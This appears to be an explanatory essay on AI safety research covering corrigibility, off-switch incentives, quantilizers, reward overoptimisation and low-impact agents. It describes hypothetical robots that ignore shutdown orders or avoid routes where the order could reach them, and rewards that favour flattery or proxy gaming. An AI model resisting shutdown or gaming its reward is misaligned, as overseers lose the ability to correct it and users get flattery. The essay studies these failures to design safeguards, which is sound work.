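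Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things. If the strange squares had held gold, it would have given up 24 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer questions. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because only differences in reward are meaningful. If the robot compares every plan with staying where it is, it tends not to move when it is very unsure. In a preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the robot's typical behaviour on the original maps.

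In simulations where lava covered 5% of the new maps, robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when both had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target. The experiments used simulated engineers, and every reward was a weighted sum of features. The method also works only if the rewards the robot considers include the true reward or something close to it.

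### When an uncertain agent accepts correction

Uncertainty about what people want can also give a robot a reason to let them overrule it. Suppose a robot is about to polish its owner's table, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth 4 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −2. Going ahead is worth 1.6 on average. Letting her stop it is worth 2.4 if she always decides correctly, because the robot then avoids the loss. If she decides wrongly with probability e, deferring to her is worth 2.4 − 3.2e, which is better than going ahead only if she is wrong less than a quarter of the time. If the robot were certain that she wanted the table polished, it would gain nothing by deferring.

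*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, infers the person's preferences from her orders so far, and decides whether to obey. If its model of her is correct, the robot obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The paper proves that such a robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if her orders are sometimes mistaken, but this supports disobedience only when the robot's model is correct.

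Suppose the robot thinks the owner cares only about cleanliness, and it can use nothing (cleanliness 0), soap (1) or bleach (2). She orders soap because she dislikes the fumes from bleach. Under the robot's model, bleach is best if she values cleanliness, and using nothing is best if she dislikes it. Soap is never the best choice, so the robot will never use it, however often she asks. A robot that also considered fumes could make sense of the order and follow it.

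The simulations showed the same pattern. Robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

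Having the right goal on the list doesn't guarantee that the robot will recognise it, either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another, the robot may remain unsure which goal a person has after seeing her take one of them, even if she never makes mistakes. Suppose "leave the study" is the owner's only good order if she wants to protect a vase, but one of two equally good orders if she wants another room cleaned first. If the robot initially considers the two goals equally likely, the order raises its belief that she wants to protect the vase to only two thirds.

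### A fault that no order can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a robot's reason to defer. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which, and the robot is supposed to learn it from her orders. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe action's, so a faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she orders and whatever it learns from her.

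The robot is faulty and the risky action is bad in 5% of cases. The loss in each of those cases is 50, which averages 2.5 across all cases. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the person would do better without the robot. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth more than shutting down. The earlier proofs that uncertain robots accept correction don't apply, because they assume the robot draws correct conclusions from what it observes.

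Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order fixes this example. The person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that ignores her, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will take any route on which it can't receive the order. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't work well either. A large reward makes robots that aren't faulty shut themselves down, and if the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise get, any trivial advantage of avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it.

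Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. He considers such a system feasible but didn't build one. The recommendation is sound. An off switch is most useful when the model of preferences is wrong, so it shouldn't depend on that model being right.

### Noticing that no explanation fits

A robot could stop relying on its list of possible goals if it knew the list was incomplete. Milli and colleagues tested a simple check for this, in which the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it fits its model to that order alone and checks whether the ordered action is the best one under the fitted model. With a suitable model, it nearly always is. If the check often fails, as it would with the order for soap, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the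 original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't.

Carey objects that the check relies on the robot perceiving orders correctly. If a bug makes the robot record "shut down" and "carry on" as the same action, the robot will appear to predict every order perfectly, pass the check and then always carry on.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a check that works on each correction separately. Many methods fix β, the reliability of a person's choices, in advance. Their robot estimates β along with her objective and treats a low value as a sign that it doesn't understand her. When a person pushes a robot arm to correct it, the estimate is

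β = k / ( 2λ × ( effort² − least effort² ) )

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, λ is the weight the model puts on effort, and "least effort" is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about.

Suppose the robot's model of the owner's preferences includes only the cup's height above the table. If she pushes the cup straight down with an effort of 1.1 when 1 was enough, the squares of the two efforts differ by 0.21. If she instead turns the cup upright with an effort of 10, and this happens to lower it by the same amount, the difference is 99, and β is about 470 times smaller. The robot then treats her push as probably unrelated to height and hardly changes its objective. A robot with a fixed β would have learned that she wants the cup lower.

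Twelve people tested the method by correcting a robot arm on four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought the features of its path significantly closer to those of the desired path. When it had the feature, it did equally well with or without the estimate. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning when the robot estimated β, but their ratings of whether it had done the task as they wanted didn't differ significantly. That makes sense, since the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong objective but doesn't teach it the right one. A robot that can't interpret a correction keeps its old objective, and if that objective is dangerous, it should stop or ask for help instead.

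The check can also fail when a known feature happens to explain the correction. In another test, people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. Some of their paths also stayed away from a laptop, so the robot became confident that they were protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as robots consider more possible objectives, because more of them will fit any given correction. This complicates the advice to include extra features, which make a robot more likely to obey but also make it harder for the robot to detect that a feature it needs is missing.

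*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent able to modify itself could also discard concepts such as consent or harm if they don't help it score well on a narrow measure. It would then treat corrections about them as noise or isolated exceptions. The argument is theoretical and isn't meant to describe deployed systems.

As Großmann points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), people's behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they intend, which is a reason to want safeguards that don't depend on inferring preferences.

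### Staying close to familiar behaviour

One such safeguard is the KL penalty, which at moderate strength kept the worst output rare in the three-output example. But the penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from its starting point, so it also holds back good changes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) makes this criticism of existing methods and proposes penalising only behaviour outside the range covered by the reward model's training data. The model can then move far from its starting point as long as the reward model's predictions remain valid. In the paper's experiments, this approach avoided overoptimization better than the other methods tested.

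The idea resembles inverse reward design, since in both the agent treats a reward as unreliable outside the conditions that produced it. Neither approach helps when the reward is wrong about familiar behaviour. For example, a reward trained on users' approval can favour flattery, because flattering answers are familiar.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model is trained on a wider range of behaviour. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation became less severe from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement levelled off after three rounds. The most robust version restarted from the original model in every round, though this somewhat limited what training could achieve.

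### Picking at random from the best few per cent

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits harm with a guarantee. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as those a person might take, by their proxy score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its probability in the original distribution.

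Suppose a human cleaner is equally likely to clean a kitchen in any of 100,000 ways, and one of them mixes two products, producing a toxic gas that does $50,000 of harm. Suppose too that the proxy measures only shine and ranks this way of cleaning first.

| Agent | Chance of choosing the toxic mixture | Expected harm per clean |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the cleaner | 1 in 100,000 | $0.50 |
| Picks from the top 10% | 1 in 10,000 | $5 |
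| Picks from the top 1% | 1 in 1,000 | $50 |
| Maximises the proxy | Certain | $50,000 |

The top 1% contains 1,000 methods, so none of them can become more than 100 times as likely as before. The expected harm therefore can't be more than 100 times what it was, even if every harmful method is in the top 1%. In general, if the agent chooses from the top fraction q, the limit is 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. Whether the harm is acceptable depends on how safe the original behaviour was, and most households wouldn't accept an expected $50 of damage per clean.

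The same limit applies to benefits. A 1% quantilizer can make an outcome at most 100 times as likely, so if people find a brilliant solution one time in a million, the quantilizer finds it at most one time in 10,000. The limit covers only a single choice. If a harmful plan takes three unusual steps and the agent quantilizes each step separately, the plan can become a million times as likely (100 × 100 × 100). This is one reason MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

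The three-output example, in which the worst output has the highest proxy score, shows what happens when bad behaviour isn't rare.

| Fraction kept | Share of the worst output | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 0.74 |
| Top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top 1% | 100% | 0.40 |

The 1% quantilizer keeps only the worst output. Best-of-100 selection has a similar problem and the same limit, because a response is at most 100 times as likely to appear among 100 samples as in one. For any quantilizer, this raises the question of where "trusted" distributions come from (*Embedded Agency*, 2019).

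Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined another assumption, that the effects the proxy leaves out can only be harmful. If they can also be beneficial, by up to an amount c, the guarantee becomes

expected true value ≥ expected proxy score − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

where k is the average unmeasured harm, after subtracting any unmeasured benefits, when the agent imitates people. In the kitchen example, k is $0.50. If some methods could also do $10 worth of unmeasured good, the possible loss for a 1% quantilizer rises from $50 to $1,040. The cleaner's harmful methods may have been much worse than the average suggests, because her good ones made up for them, and the quantilizer might pick only the harmful ones. If the unmeasured benefits have no limit, the guarantee disappears, and only imitation is safe.

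Carey also ran tests on a driving task, a simulated hopping robot and a pinball game. Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it and did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. A 1% quantilizer also did much better than imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These small 2019 experiments suggest that quantilizing is safer than maximising, but they don't show that it usually improves on copying people.

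### Marking down uncertain scores

An agent can also limit optimisation by trusting a score less when it is uncertain. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to use an ensemble of several reward models and check how much their scores differ. Suppose three models give a good answer 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, and a bad one 0.20, 0.70 and 1.02. The bad answer has the higher average, 0.64 against 0.62, but the good answer wins if the agent compares their lowest scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes uncertainty estimates, often from ensembles, as a practical direction for reducing overoptimisation.

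Ensembles take more compute to train and run than a single model, and they only reveal errors on which their members disagree. If every member learned from the same labelers that a confident tone deserves a high score, they will all give high scores to false statements made confidently.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same principle to best-of-n selection by replacing the reward r with

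r − λ × α

where α estimates how uncertain the reward is and λ sets the degree of caution. In the three-output example, the worst output scores 0.64 and the best 0.62. If their uncertainties were 0.30 and 0.05 and λ were 1, their adjusted scores would be 0.34 and 0.57, so the system would choose the best output. The adjustment would also reject an excellent answer if it were unusual enough. The paper's tests use benchmarks of mathematics and reasoning, where answers can be checked. They are therefore a good test of whether caution improves accuracy, but a less direct one of how it would work when people disagree about what a good answer is.

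Any of these methods can leave errors in place, so developers need an independent check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the finished system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

### Does a cautious agent still need to know what people want?

Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent must know something about human preferences to limit harm by changing the world as little as possible, because no agent can have a low impact according to every possible utility function. He imagined an AI with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, red or blue light, and its makers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Everyone would call the war a large impact and the yellow light a small one. But one could write a utility function that ranks a yellow light in that room as the worst possible outcome,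 and by that standard starting the war would be more cautious than turning on the light.

The agent also cannot simply avoid irreversible changes, because disturbing the air in a room is irreversible, just like breaking a vase. A low-impact agent has to treat the vase as important and the air currents as unimportant, and that distinction comes from people. Armstrong concluded that such an agent needs at least a simplified account of human preferences, and he thought the same was true of agents designed to accept correction. He warned that this account may be hidden in a method's assumptions. The safeguards above support his conclusion, since inverse reward design needs a list of features that might matter, and a quantilizer needs a distribution of actions that someone has judged mostly safe.

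Armstrong also thought low impact would be easier to describe than human values in full. People disagree deeply about morality, but nearly all of them would tell a robot not to smash vases and not to worry about air currents, so the same description could serve people with very different values.

Rohin Shah, who had worked on learning people's biases from data, doubted that the formal argument mattered so much. It covers every possible utility function, including absurd ones, and researchers often get decent results on problems that can't be solved in full generality. An AI that described the world in natural terms probably wouldn't take the yellow-light function seriously. Shah thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, but not in a chance of failure below one in a billion. Armstrong replied that ruling out the yellow-light function was exactly what he had in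 mind, since someone has to define which utility functions are reasonable. He said his view came mainly from his own failed attempts to design such agents.

On both views, the agent uses some notion of what is reasonable, but Shah thinks it could acquire one without a formal definition. A language model trained on human writing has probably learned that vases matter more than air currents, but it may not act on that knowledge when a high score depends on breaking a vase.

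Alex Turner rejected the framing and distinguished a large effect on utility from a large effect on attainable utility, which is how well the agent could achieve various goals if it tried. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) applies this idea by limiting how much an agent changes its own ability to pursue the correct objective. Turning on a yellow light barely changes an agent's ability to pursue most goals, while a nuclear war would change its ability to pursue nearly all of them. This gives a reason to treat the war as the larger impact without listing everything people value.

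Turner's approach reduces what designers have to specify, but it doesn't entirely remove Armstrong's problem. Someone still has to choose which goals to include and how much weight to give each, and a measure that gave enough weight to the yellow-light function would again favour the war.

Armstrong's claim about agreement is convincing for vases and wars, but people sometimes disagree about small impacts too. The robot's owner may think throwing out the old newspapers in the attic changes nothing important, while her husband has been saving them for years. The robot could leave alone anything that either of them would mind losing. This rule requires less agreement than deciding which room to clean first, but the robot would have little to do in a house full of things that somebody wants to keep.
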